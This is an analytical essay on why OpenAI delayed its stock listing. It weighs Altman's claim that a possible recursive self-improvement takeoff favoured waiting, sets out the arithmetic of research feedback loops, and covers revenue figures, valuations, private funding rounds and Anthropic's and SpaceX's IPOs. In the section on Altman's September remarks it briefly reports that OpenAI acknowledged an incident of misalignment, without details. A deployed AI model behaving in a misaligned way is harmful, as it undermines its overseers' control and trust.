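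The paraphrases also change what would trigger a delay. In Babu's summary, the trigger is OpenAI's AI becoming able to create new AI on its own. Altman instead wrote about how fast a "potential RSI takeoff looks like it could be". By that wording, OpenAI would have a reason to wait as soon as its managers expected a fast takeoff, even before any AI had improved itself.

Some social media posts claimed that Altman had told staff RSI was less than six months away. None of the published quotations contains such a date, and Babu, PYMNTS, Bloomberg Law and The Decoder did not report one. Such a date would also fit badly with the essay Altman and Pachocki published the same day, in which they expected AI to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. The claim may have come from confusion with an easier target OpenAI had set for September 2026.

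The Information also reported on a model codenamed 5.6. Pachocki called it a big step up from GPT-5.5 and said OpenAI might release it in June, according to The Decoder. Bloomberg Law presented his comments as separate from Altman's message.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires a loop in which each AI system does research faster or better than the last, and so produces a better successor. A "takeoff" is the period of very rapid progress that such a loop might cause.

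AI can greatly speed up research without a feedback loop. As an invented example, suppose a company's researchers need 12 months to develop each generation of models. An AI assistant then doubles their speed, and later assistants are no more helpful than the first. Each generation takes 6 months, so ten generations take five years instead of ten.

Now suppose that each generation also doubles the speed of the research that produces the next one. The first takes 6 months, the second 3, the third 1.5, and so on, so ten generations take just under a year. If the first generation takes T months and each one multiplies research speed by r, the total time for any number of generations stays below T ÷ (1 − 1/r), which is 12 months here. If each generation makes research only 10% faster, the limit is 66 months.

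No real company could keep halving the time for long, because some of the work can only go as fast as the chips allow. Suppose training runs and tests take up 20% of the original 12 months. Even if AI did everything else instantly, each generation would still need 2.4 months, so research could never go more than five times as fast as before. To get past that limit, the company would need more or better chips, or methods that use less computing power.

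A single measurement of research speed therefore can't show whether RSI has begun. A company that has doubled its research speed might have a useful assistant or be early in a self-improvement loop. A loop would become apparent only if the speed kept rising because each new model was a better researcher than the last.

### OpenAI's targets for automated research

On a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI set targets for building AI that can do research. Pachocki predicted systems that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported at the time. Its writer called AI that can do research to improve itself a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

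OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first target, an automated research intern. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reported that the company defined this as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system speeds up human researchers, but people still decide what to study and judge the results, so it does not complete the loop that RSI requires.

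OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People delegate many tasks they would never have done themselves. If, hypothetically, a researcher would have done only a tenth of the delegated work, the agents would save about a third of a day per human workday, minus the time spent checking their output.

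Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and published the result. That is a fair reason not to treat the announcement as proof of a particular speed-up, but a weaker reason to doubt that the system exists. In the summer, before OpenAI announced that it had met the goal, its researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. Brown works for OpenAI too, but the definition is modest enough that his answer is easy to believe.

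The March 2028 target is closer to RSI. An AI would be capable of RSI if it could choose research questions, run the experiments and use the results to build a better successor. But Altman and Pachocki's essay describes AI doing a large part of the research alongside people, so OpenAI could meet this target while people still controlled each round of improvement. In September, OpenAI said it was making "strong progress" towards the target and kept the date.

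### Why a fast takeoff might be a reason to wait

Altman seems to argue that AI may soon begin to improve itself, which could change technology and the world in ways that nobody can foresee. A private company can respond to such changes more freely than a listed one. On this view, the faster AI looks likely to improve itself, the more OpenAI gains by delaying the listing.

It was reasonable in June to think that recursive self-improvement might come soon, and the evidence became stronger over the following months. But a delay helps only if OpenAI is still private when the takeoff happens, so the argument needs a more precise date. If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, its shares will have been trading for about 9 to 14 months by March 2028. A company that wanted to be private when AI took over much of its research would have to wait until at least 2028.

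Altman might reply that the speed of a takeoff matters more than when it begins. A company could wait out a takeoff that lasted a few months, but probably not one that lasted ten years. This would explain his phrase "the faster", but the argument justifies delaying a listing from autumn 2026 to spring 2027 only if a takeoff might begin, and become fairly well understood, between those dates. In the same message he said he expected to list within a year, so he either thought such a takeoff unlikely in that time or expected other considerations to outweigh it.

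The possibility of unpredictable change does not clearly favour waiting either. A company that doesn't know what is coming has good reason to raise cash first, because cash is useful in almost any future. Uncertainty also raises the price of new companies' shares in Pástor and Veronesi's model of IPOs.

Waiting would pay if OpenAI's managers were more confident of a takeoff than investors were. Suppose that the company would be worth $5 trillion after a successful takeoff and $800 billion without one. Managers think the chance of a takeoff is 20%, which makes the company worth $1.64 trillion on average. Investors think the chance is 5% and value it at $1.01 trillion. If OpenAI sold 4% of itself, it would receive about $40 billion for shares that its managers thought were worth about $66 billion. (All these numbers are invented.)

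However, a private sale at the same price would cause the same loss, so this is an argument against selling shares to anyone. OpenAI was still trying to sell shares privately in December. Private investors might pay more if OpenAI showed them its unreleased research in confidence, which would be harder to do with the public. But that advantage comes from keeping the technology secret, and Altman did not mention secrecy in the published parts of his message.

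The claim that a private company is freer to act is better supported. If AI began improving itself rapidly, OpenAI might want to move many of its chips from paying customers to research, and a listed company would soon have to report the lost revenue publicly. A listing would matter less if OpenAI decided to keep its charter's promise to help a rival close to building AGI. Many shareholders would object, but they would have little power over the directors.

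A takeoff would disrupt the listing most if it happened during the share sale. If OpenAI's best model became far more capable in the month between the public filing and the first day of trading, the company might have to rewrite its description of the business and give investors time to read it. This is a good reason not to sell shares during a takeoff, but a weaker reason to delay a sale that would happen months before one, when the prospectus would be easier to get right.

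Staying private also conflicts with OpenAI's stated view on disclosing automated research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI argued in its September announcement that ordinary people should know how the strongest AI models are advancing and what those models contribute to research at the companies that build them. While private, OpenAI can choose how much of this to publish. A prospectus would make it legally liable for omissions, at least those that mattered to investors.

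### Faster progress also needs more money

Altman himself raised the main argument against a delay. According to PYMNTS and The Decoder, he told staff in the same message that OpenAI might list sooner because it needed money for computing power and infrastructure.

AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to carry out experiments. A company with twice as many chips could run roughly twice as many of these systems at once, or give each one twice as much computing power for experiments. In a takeoff, even a small lead might grow with each round of self-improvement, so extra chips would be worth more than usual. The evidence that would make Altman want to stay private would therefore also make him want more capital to buy chips.

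The benefit of staying private and the benefit of the extra money from listing probably both rise with the expected speed of a takeoff. Altman's conclusion that a faster takeoff favours delay holds only if the benefit of staying private rises faster, and he gave no reason in the published quotations to think it does.

Data centres take a long time to build, which strengthens the objection. Money raised after a takeoff has begun might arrive too late to buy much computing power for it, so a company that expected a takeoff in 2028 would want the money well before then.

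This objection fails if OpenAI can raise enough from private investors to buy the chips while staying private. A takeoff would then be a reason to delay going public for as long as those investors kept funding the company, so Altman's argument depends on their willingness to invest as much as on anything about AI. More efficient methods, which automated researchers might help to find, could also reduce the need for money. But a company in a race would probably use the chips it saved to run more experiments.

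### A convenient reason

RSI was also a convenient explanation for a company that might have struggled to list at the price it wanted, as The Decoder suspected. PYMNTS cited a forecast that OpenAI would lose $14 billion in 2026 and noted that only 5.5% of its 900 million weekly users paid. (PYMNTS also put annualised revenue at $20 billion, below the $24 billion that OpenAI's monthly figure implied in March, so some of its numbers may have been out of date.)

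Events later that month supported this suspicion. On 25 June, OpenAI's advisers reportedly gave its managers a choice between listing in 2026 at less than $1 trillion and waiting until 2027 to try for the full amount, according to PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026), an analysis by a company that collects data on private markets. Altman reportedly refused to lower the target. The reported choice was about price, not RSI. PitchBook warned that OpenAI had confirmed none of this. Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of OpenAI who had compared it to WeWork, passed on a similar account as a rumour.

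Altman had also been unenthusiastic about listing before he connected it to RSI. In December 2025 he said he was excited in some ways for OpenAI to be a public company, but "in some ways I think it'd be really annoying", Fortune reported. So RSI was probably not the original source of his reluctance, though it may have given him a better reason for it.

Altman may still have been sincere. OpenAI had been working towards automated research since at least October 2025, and he could have believed that recursive self-improvement (RSI) was near while also wanting a higher share price. A company that expects its technology to improve quickly will also expect a better price if it waits. Altman was writing to employees, many of whom owned shares and had reason to ask why the listing should be delayed. RSI was an easier reason to give them than concern that Anthropic was growing faster.

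### What Altman said in September

By September, Altman was giving a different reason for waiting. He discussed the Hugging Face attack in an interview for the first episode of a podcast from the technology newsletter Sources, which Sources' *Trailer* scheduled for 1 September. He said OpenAI had slowed parts of its most advanced research and delayed a major run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company’s momentum," he said, according to Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*.

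Two days later, Allen (2026) reported in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* that Altman thought progress on alignment and safety would determine the pace. On 12 September, Altman applied the same reasoning to the listing. He told Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, "I would say not 2026," according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). He said OpenAI had a lot to do first, including "what is going to be required for safety and alignment" and working out how the industry and governments could cooperate.

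This overlaps with the argument in the Slack message, because an AI that improves itself is more dangerous if nobody can make it act as people intend. But the two arguments lead to different decisions. In June, Altman wanted to keep OpenAI flexible in case the technology moved very fast, and that reason for waiting would disappear if it moved slowly. In September, he wanted time to make the technology safe, so slow progress on alignment would be a reason to wait longer.

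The September version has better evidence, since the attack had already led OpenAI to slow its research. But safety work has no known end date, and in August Friar had tied the listing date to growth instead. If safety were the main condition for listing, OpenAI would need to explain what had to be safe first, and Altman named no such test in his published remarks.

OpenAI was also continuing the automation that had worried Altman in June. It announced its automated research intern five days after the date set for the podcast, and a day after acknowledging another incident of misalignment, Engadget reported. By the reasoning in the Slack message, meeting the target was another reason to delay the listing.

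### Anthropic listed anyway

Anthropic faced the same question in November, with more evidence that AI was speeding up its research, and went ahead with its listing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied internal company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

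At double the rate, a year's progress would now take about six months, but this does not show that Anthropic had reached RSI. People could still have been directing the work, and the estimate covers tasks with clear goals, which are easier to automate than deciding what to study. To show a loop like the one in the example above, METR would need to find that better AI researchers were raising the rate further. Readers also can't check much of the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

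Five days later, Anthropic amended its S-1. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company can meet by either observing such acceleration or expecting it. Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not because of what it had observed from current ones. The trigger in Altman's June sentence was also an expectation of what was coming. Anthropic went public nine days after the amendment.

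Anthropic said in its registration statement that it expected AI to accelerate its research, and it still raised $81 billion. It also kept important details of its research secret while it was selling shares. Both facts weaken the idea that a company has to be private as a takeoff approaches. Anthropic's choice to list fits the objection about computing power better, because it already had plenty of cash but had committed to pay several times that amount for computing.

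Anthropic may have made a mistake by listing. By early December it had been listed for little more than two weeks, which was too short a time to show how a public company would cope if research kept getting faster. It had also been preparing its IPO since at least June, and stopping nine days before the first trade would have been much harder than it was for OpenAI to wait, since OpenAI had not yet filed publicly. Anthropic's founders also hold most of the votes, so they gave up less control than founders usually do.

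OpenAI's Foundation chooses the whole board, so the company would not necessarily have had less freedom. But it had less evidence that investors would pay the price it wanted. That difference explains the companies' different dates at least as well as any difference in how soon they expected AI to improve itself.

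## How much money OpenAI needs and at what valuation it can raise it

In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI cuts its valuation target to $1.25tn* (2026). Spread evenly over five years, that is $120 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, or $40 billion a year at that rate, so its revenue would have to triple to cover the computing alone.

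OpenAI can't drop this plan without renegotiating or breaking contracts. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman locked in roughly the same $600 billion in data-centre spending through deals in 2025. OpenAI has not published the contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much of that spending it could still avoid.

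The Journal reported that Friar worried OpenAI might be unable to pay for its computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly, and that the board questioned why Altman kept signing more of them. Altman and Friar issued a joint statement dismissing the reports of a disagreement.

OpenAI missed its revenue target for the first quarter of 2026, and ChatGPT had fallen short of the company's goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. For 2026, OpenAI expected to take in $30 billion and pay out $25 billion more than it received. Even if it met its revenue targets, it could spend all $122 billion from its March funding round within three years.

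Later projections were much larger. According to Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI expected to burn about $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, after burning $8.5 billion in 2025. Blake's article is a brief second-hand account on a small site, so the figure may not be accurate. If it is right, OpenAI would need about $156 billion beyond what it raised in March, less any cash it already had. That is about as much as SpaceX and Anthropic together raised in the two largest IPOs ever, so one listing would probably not be enough.

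### Revenue and losses in 2026

OpenAI shares some quarterly figures with its investors, and journalists have obtained them. The table takes first-quarter revenue from Wheatley's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026) and the rest from The Next Web's *OpenAI’s quarterly revenue reportedly hits $10bn as its losses grow* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
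|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | not reported | not reported |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | $1.50 |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion | $1.09 |

The adjusted loss excludes staff shares, which cost $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界 that cites the Journal. Including them brings the operating loss to about $13.5 billion.

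The loss per dollar of revenue fell by more than a quarter. But revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the two quarters while the adjusted loss rose by $0.8 billion, so costs rose by $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. Growth can't make OpenAI profitable until that figure falls below a dollar. It may fall, since some of the cost was probably for research that will bring in revenue later.

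An operating loss also differs from cash burn. If OpenAI buys $5 billion of chips that last five years, it pays the $5 billion now but records a cost of only $1 billion a year. Shares given to staff are a cost in the accounts but use no cash. OpenAI's adjusted operating losses for the second and third quarters came to $21 billion, so its forecast of $25 billion in cash burn for the whole year now looks low, but it could still be right.

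The third-quarter growth was a recovery. In August, OpenAI told investors that sales had sped up since it launched new models in July, but it gave no numbers, Wheatley reported. The quarter's results supported the claim. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credited demand for the newer models and for business products. A Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), also mentioned "aggressive price cuts". Brockman said sales to businesses had doubled during the quarter and now made up more than half of revenue.

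### How $10 billion a quarter becomes $50 billion a year

OpenAI told investors that it had ended September with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, but four times its third-quarter revenue is $40 billion.

Most of the gap could come from growth within the quarter. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI took in $2.5 billion in July, $3.3 billion in August and $4.2 billion in September. The quarter would add up to $10 billion, but September times twelve would be about $50 billion. Both numbers would be correct, but multiplying by twelve assumes that every month for a year will match September.

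OpenAI's own method combines the revenue from active subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage based on recent data, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Subscriptions are fairly predictable, but usage is less so because a business that pays for each task can switch to a cheaper model at any time.

In September, Axios and other outlets had reported a larger figure, $70 billion in annualised revenue. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that the $20 billion difference came from accounting methods, not lost business. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share. The $70 billion figure was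 an attempt to state OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors had asked for a direct comparison. US accounting rules allow both methods.

Annualised figures may also explain why reports of OpenAI's 2025 revenue differ. Semafor reported in April that revenue had tripled to $21 billion in 2025, and that annualised revenue of about $25 billion therefore implied growth of only 19% in 2026. The Decoder and most other outlets put 2025 revenue at about $13 billion. The $21 billion was probably the annualised rate at the end of the year. If the lower figure is right, OpenAI is growing much faster, since its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 alone was $22.4 billion.

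After September, though, OpenAI's annualised revenue stopped growing. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Landymore reported that the Journal's sources mainly blamed the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2 and said customers were not spending more than before. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company was "still in the very early stages of realizing the economic potential" of AI, and pointed to advertising and cybersecurity.

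If annualized revenue stays at $50 billion, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion. That would be 25% more than in the third quarter, even though sales would not have grown since September. Revenue for the year would be about $35 billion, above the $30 billion OpenAI was aiming for at the start of 2026. A buyer who read only the annual accounts in a prospectus could therefore miss the autumn slowdown, unless OpenAI described it as a trend.

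### What a higher valuation is worth

When a company sells new shares, the buyers' stake is the money raised divided by the post-money valuation, which includes the new cash. If OpenAI raised $60 billion at a post-money valuation of $1 trillion, it would sell 6% of the company. At $852 billion, its valuation in March, it would sell about 7%.

Suppose OpenAI has 940 million shares and sells 60 million new ones at $1,000 each. It then has a billion shares and a valuation of $1 trillion. A shareholder who had 1% of the company before the sale now has 0.94%, a reduction called dilution. If the price was fair, dilution doesn't make the shareholder poorer, because the company now has $60 billion more in cash.

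Dilution costs existing shareholders money when the share price is too low. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion after the sale but sold the shares at a valuation of $852 billion, its earlier shareholders would give up an extra 1% of the company, or about $10 billion. That is slightly less than OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in a single quarter.

The valuation affects existing shareholders more than OpenAI's bank balance. A valuation of $1 trillion instead of $852 billion would add about 17% to the value of every employee's shares, and a higher share price lets the company offer new hires fewer shares. It also makes later fundraising cheaper, which matters more to a company that may need to sell shares several times than to one that will do it once.

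### The choice put to Altman in June

OpenAI's advisers reportedly offered a choice in June between listing in 2026 for less than $1 trillion and waiting until 2027, and Altman rejected the earlier listing, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). Waiting helped OpenAI's case for $1 trillion because its revenue grew. That valuation was about 37 times annualized second-quarter revenue, which was $26.8 billion, but only 25 times annualized third-quarter revenue. The investors who bought shares in March had also paid about 37 times revenue, so Altman's price was not outlandish even in June.

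But waiting also delayed funding. A listing would release the $35 billion of Amazon's investment that is still conditional, so a $60 billion IPO in autumn 2026 could have brought in as much as $95 billion. For a company short of cash, the $10 billion that existing shareholders would have lost by accepting an $852 billion valuation looks small by comparison. However, OpenAI had closed its $122 billion round only three months earlier and had enough money to wait.

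### The private round in the autumn

In September, OpenAI asked private investors for $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, well above the $1 trillion Altman was targeting in June. Two investors told Reuters that OpenAI had first wanted a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to bdnews24's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). OpenAI presented the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to a possible IPO, The Next Web reported, citing CNBC.

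Within weeks, some investors had objected to the $1.4 trillion valuation, and on 22 October OpenAI lowered its target to $1.25 trillion. Investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading the round with Coatue, a US investment firm, and OpenAI wanted them to sign by the end of the following week.

The confusion over revenue may have contributed to the cut, though no published account gives it as a cause. A valuation of $1.4 trillion was 20 times the annualised revenue of $70 billion investors had heard about in September, but 28 times the $50 billion in the documents of 8 October, two weeks before the cut. Investors who understood the two accounting methods had no reason to pay less, because the business was the same, but others may have felt that the price had gone up.

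By the 30 October deadline, some investors had reduced their planned investments, and OpenAI lowered its goal from $30 billion to as much as $20 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). AI-related shares had fallen sharply that day. OpenAI also planned to approach wealthy individuals and family offices, which manage rich families' money.

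CNBC reported that the $1.25 trillion valuation excludes the new money, while the Financial Times reported that it includes it. The difference hardly matters for a round this small, since buyers investing $20 billion would get 1.57% of the company by CNBC's account and 1.6% by the Financial Times'.

OpenAI completed the first part of the round on 6 November, receiving $11 billion from investors including SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. The total had reached $15 billion by 12 November, according to a CNBC report cited in an X post that 24/7 Wall St. carried in *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). But on 1 December the Financial Times still gave a figure of about $11 billion, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). The lower figure may cover only the first part.

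The round was still unfinished on 1 December, and OpenAI had given investors more time. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client had shown interest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (The News International, 2026) reported that investors worried most about the valuation and next about OpenAI's need for cash. It also quoted the Financial Times as saying it was "too soon to say OpenAI has missed its window".

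Friar gave a more positive account in November, saying that the round was still open and that the valuation was almost one and a half times March's, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). The valuation had risen 47%, from $852 billion to $1.25 trillion. Quarterly revenue had grown faster, by about 75% between the first quarter and the third, so the new investors were paying about 31 times annualized revenue (four times the quarterly figure), compared with 37 times in March.

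The bigger weakness in Friar's answer is that the sale was small. A few buyers paid $11 billion for less than 1% of OpenAI, which is weak evidence that thousands of investors would pay the same price per share for 5%. The $11 billion would cover roughly one quarter's adjusted operating loss. SoftBank, one of the named buyers, already had tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI shares, which it could value more highly if the round went through at a high price.

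### The down-round trap

This year OpenAI has not had a down round, which is a share sale at a lower valuation than the one before. Cutting the target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion is embarrassing, but the lower target is still well above the March valuation.

Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argues that OpenAI is caught in a "down-round trap". Public investors can now buy Anthropic, which has higher revenue and much smaller losses, so they would buy OpenAI only at a heavy discount. A listing would probably value OpenAI at far less than $1.25 trillion. Pejic thinks this would leave it with comparatively little cash for a contest that requires huge spending, and would damage the story that attracts investors. If OpenAI stays private, it has to keep finding private buyers at a price the public might not pay, and each sale at a high private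 price makes a lower IPO price more awkward.

Anthropic's share price provides a rough check on OpenAI's valuation. At its offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, so buyers paid about 22 times annual revenue. Applying the same multiple to OpenAI's $40 billion in revenue gives a valuation of about $880 billion, which is 30% below the private round, as Pejic predicts, but slightly above the March valuation.

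The valuation at which OpenAI can raise money changes with Anthropic's share price. Pejic puts that price at about $82 in late November and more than $110 on 1 December. By 4 December it was roughly $120, about 45% above the offer price, according to another Fortune report.

| Date | Anthropic's share price | Multiple of revenue | Same multiple applied to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, November | $83 | 22 | $880 billion |
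| About 24 November | $82 | 22 | $870 billion |
| 1 December | $110 | 29 | $1.17 trillion |
| 4 December | $120 | 32 | $1.28 trillion |

On this measure, OpenAI got out of the trap in about ten days, although its own revenue had not changed. Pejic's argument relied partly on Anthropic listing at $1.5 trillion when investors had expected $2 trillion, but at $120 a share Anthropic was worth more than $2 trillion. Anthropic's share price could fall again just as quickly, and OpenAI would have to set its own price on whatever day it listed.

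The comparison also doesn't adjust for the difference in accounting. If Anthropic's method adds as much to OpenAI's third-quarter revenue as it added to the annualised figure, OpenAI's $40 billion becomes $56 billion. The valuation based on Anthropic's offer price then rises from $880 billion to about $1.24 trillion, almost exactly the valuation OpenAI was seeking from private investors. This adjustment is rough, because it uses two rounded numbers that OpenAI gave to people it was asking for money. But accounting differences could explain most of the gap, and Pejic mentions them only in passing.

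OpenAI's losses are a reason to value it lower. For every $100 of revenue in the third quarter, OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $109, while Anthropic had an adjusted profit of $15. Including the cost of shares given to staff, both companies had operating losses, and OpenAI's was 24 times Anthropic's. OpenAI spends more than two dollars to earn each dollar of revenue, so investors should pay less for that revenue, but no formula gives the right discount. If they paid a third less per dollar of revenue than they pay for Anthropic, the $1.28 trillion figure would fall to about $855 billion, close to OpenAI's March valuation.

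Anthropic is also currently growing faster. Its revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter, while OpenAI's grew by only 18%. Pejic's figure of about 50% a quarter for both companies was right for the third quarter, but OpenAI's annualised revenue then stayed flat until the end of November. Anthropic's growth has slowed too, so a weak winter for Anthropic could narrow the gap.

The two companies also have different customers. Pejic cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic gets 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to AI models, close to double OpenAI's share. The estimate leaves out some of the ways that businesses buy AI. OpenAI has far more consumers, most of whom pay nothing. Semafor argued in April that this made OpenAI's current revenue a poor guide to its future, because Google and Amazon also looked doubtful before they found their best businesses.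 The argument is reasonable, but it also applies to many companies that never found a good business. It is also weaker now that businesses bring in most of OpenAI's revenue, which puts the company in more direct competition with Anthropic.

Even if the valuation fell, "trap" may be too strong a word. OpenAI could raise $60 billion at an $880 billion valuation by selling 6.8% of itself, compared with 4.8% at $1.25 trillion, so existing shareholders would keep a little less. Reddit and Instacart both listed well below their private valuations and are still in business. Investors who bought at $1.25 trillion would lose most, at least on paper. Some private investors negotiate for extra shares if a company lists below the price they paid, which would spread the loss to other shareholders. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's investors have such an agreement.

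Pejic's argument is stronger if a low price reflects a shortage of buyers. A company can make up for a low price by selling more shares, but only if people want them. The slow private round suggests there may not be enough buyers at $1.25 trillion, but it gives little evidence of how many there would be at $880 billion.

### Other ways to pay for computing

OpenAI had already raised around $180 billion by August 2026, according to Wheatley. No other private company has shown that it can raise as much, but the autumn round suggests that private money is running low. Investors put in $122 billion in the spring, but after more than two months OpenAI was still trying to raise $20 billion in the autumn round.

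Borrowing avoids dilution, because lenders get no shares. But OpenAI would have to pay interest, and its business doesn't yet produce the cash to do so. At 8% interest, a $60 billion loan would cost $4.8 billion a year. That would add about 11% to OpenAI's losses at the third-quarter rate, and OpenAI would still have to repay the loan. Interest rates have also risen since June, as Pejic notes. Selling shares costs more if OpenAI succeeds, because the buyers keep their part of the profits forever, but failing to pay a dividend wouldn't bankrupt OpenAI.

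OpenAI can also let other companies borrow for it. It has a $300 billion contract with the cloud company Oracle and leases a 10-gigawatt data-centre campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company. Suppliers in such deals pay for much of the construction and recover the money from OpenAI over the years. OpenAI therefore needs much less money at the start, but the later payments are partly why its commitments are so large. Wheatley warned that shares in Oracle, Nvidia and other technology companies could "nosedive" if OpenAI failed to pay, and estimated that OpenAI would need hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue. That is more than the average of $120 billion a year for computing, but it could be right for the later years if spending rises.

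Some of OpenAI's suppliers also invest in it. Nvidia, which sells it chips, agreed to invest $30 billion in the March round. If OpenAI spends the whole investment on those chips, it has in effect paid for them with its own shares, and Nvidia gets its cash back as sales. This can suit both companies, since Nvidia knows the business well and OpenAI needs the chips anyway. But an investor who also gains a customer may accept a higher share price, so these deals are a poor guide to what stock market investors would pay. In October, OpenAI was negotiating for computing capacity from the Emirates alongside the investment, which raises the same doubt about the $1.25 trillion.

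The remaining source of money is customers. At an event in San Francisco shortly before 4 December, Friar said that investors mostly asked her about trust and how OpenAI would make money, according to the Chinese site 中财网's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026). She denied that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO and said that companies invest in AI to earn revenue later. She was optimistic about earning money from ChatGPT's many free users, partly through advertising.

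In August, OpenAI said that its advertising business was on course for $1 billion a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), which is about 2% of its annualised revenue. OpenAI had roughly 850 million weekly users without a subscription in March. If advertisers paid $10 a year for each of them, OpenAI would take in $8.5 billion, or about a fifth of its adjusted operating loss at the third-quarter rate. To cover the loss, it would need about $50 a year from each free user, even if the advertising cost nothing to run.

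Brockman has also told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" is now the company's guiding measure, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*. Discounting normally means valuing a dollar expected in several years at less than a dollar today, so the measure favours products that sell soon. Faster sales would support a higher IPO price, because investors often value young companies by their revenue. But revenue is counted before costs, so if each extra dollar of sales still costs OpenAI $1.24, meeting the goal will increase the amount it has to raise.

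## Whether SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same investors' money

The amount OpenAI can raise may also depend on which companies sell shares before it. SpaceX and Anthropic sold about $179 billion of shares to the public in 2026, and those buyers can't spend the same money on OpenAI. When OpenAI announced its draft in June, the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (2026) called the announcement a test of whether investors would "stomach yet another IPO" in AI.

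The earlier share sales could use up so much of investors' money that a later company has to accept a lower price, or sell fewer shares, than if it had gone first. The order of the listings would then matter a great deal. It would matter much less if investors could easily raise more money by selling bonds or other shares.

### Valuation, cash raised and float

On 9 June, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) added up the $1.8 trillion valuation SpaceX was seeking and the latest private valuations of Anthropic ($965 billion) and OpenAI ($852 billion). Most of the shares would stay with their existing owners, so investors did not need to find the full $3.6 trillion. SpaceX sold about 4% of the company in its main offering, and there was talk of similar percentages for Anthropic and OpenAI, according to interactive investor's *SpaceX IPO*. At those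 valuations, selling 4% of each company would have raised about $145 billion.

The float is the part of a listed company that investors can trade. On the first day it roughly equals the shares sold in the IPO, but it grows as employees and early investors become free to sell. SpaceX's float was worth about $86 billion at its IPO price. It would rise to 40% of the company as restrictions on selling end by 8 December, according to Reuters' *SpaceX stock climbs as shares available for trading more than double* (2026). Those shares would be worth about $720 billion at early December's share price, and SpaceX receives nothing when their owners sell them.

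The money that new listings take from investors is therefore the cash raised plus whatever insiders sell later, not the companies' combined valuation.

### What SpaceX and Anthropic raised

SpaceX's main offering raised $75 billion. Three days after trading began, Reuters' *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (2026) reported that the banks had used their option to buy more shares, bringing the total to $85.7 billion. Some sources give the first figure and others the second.

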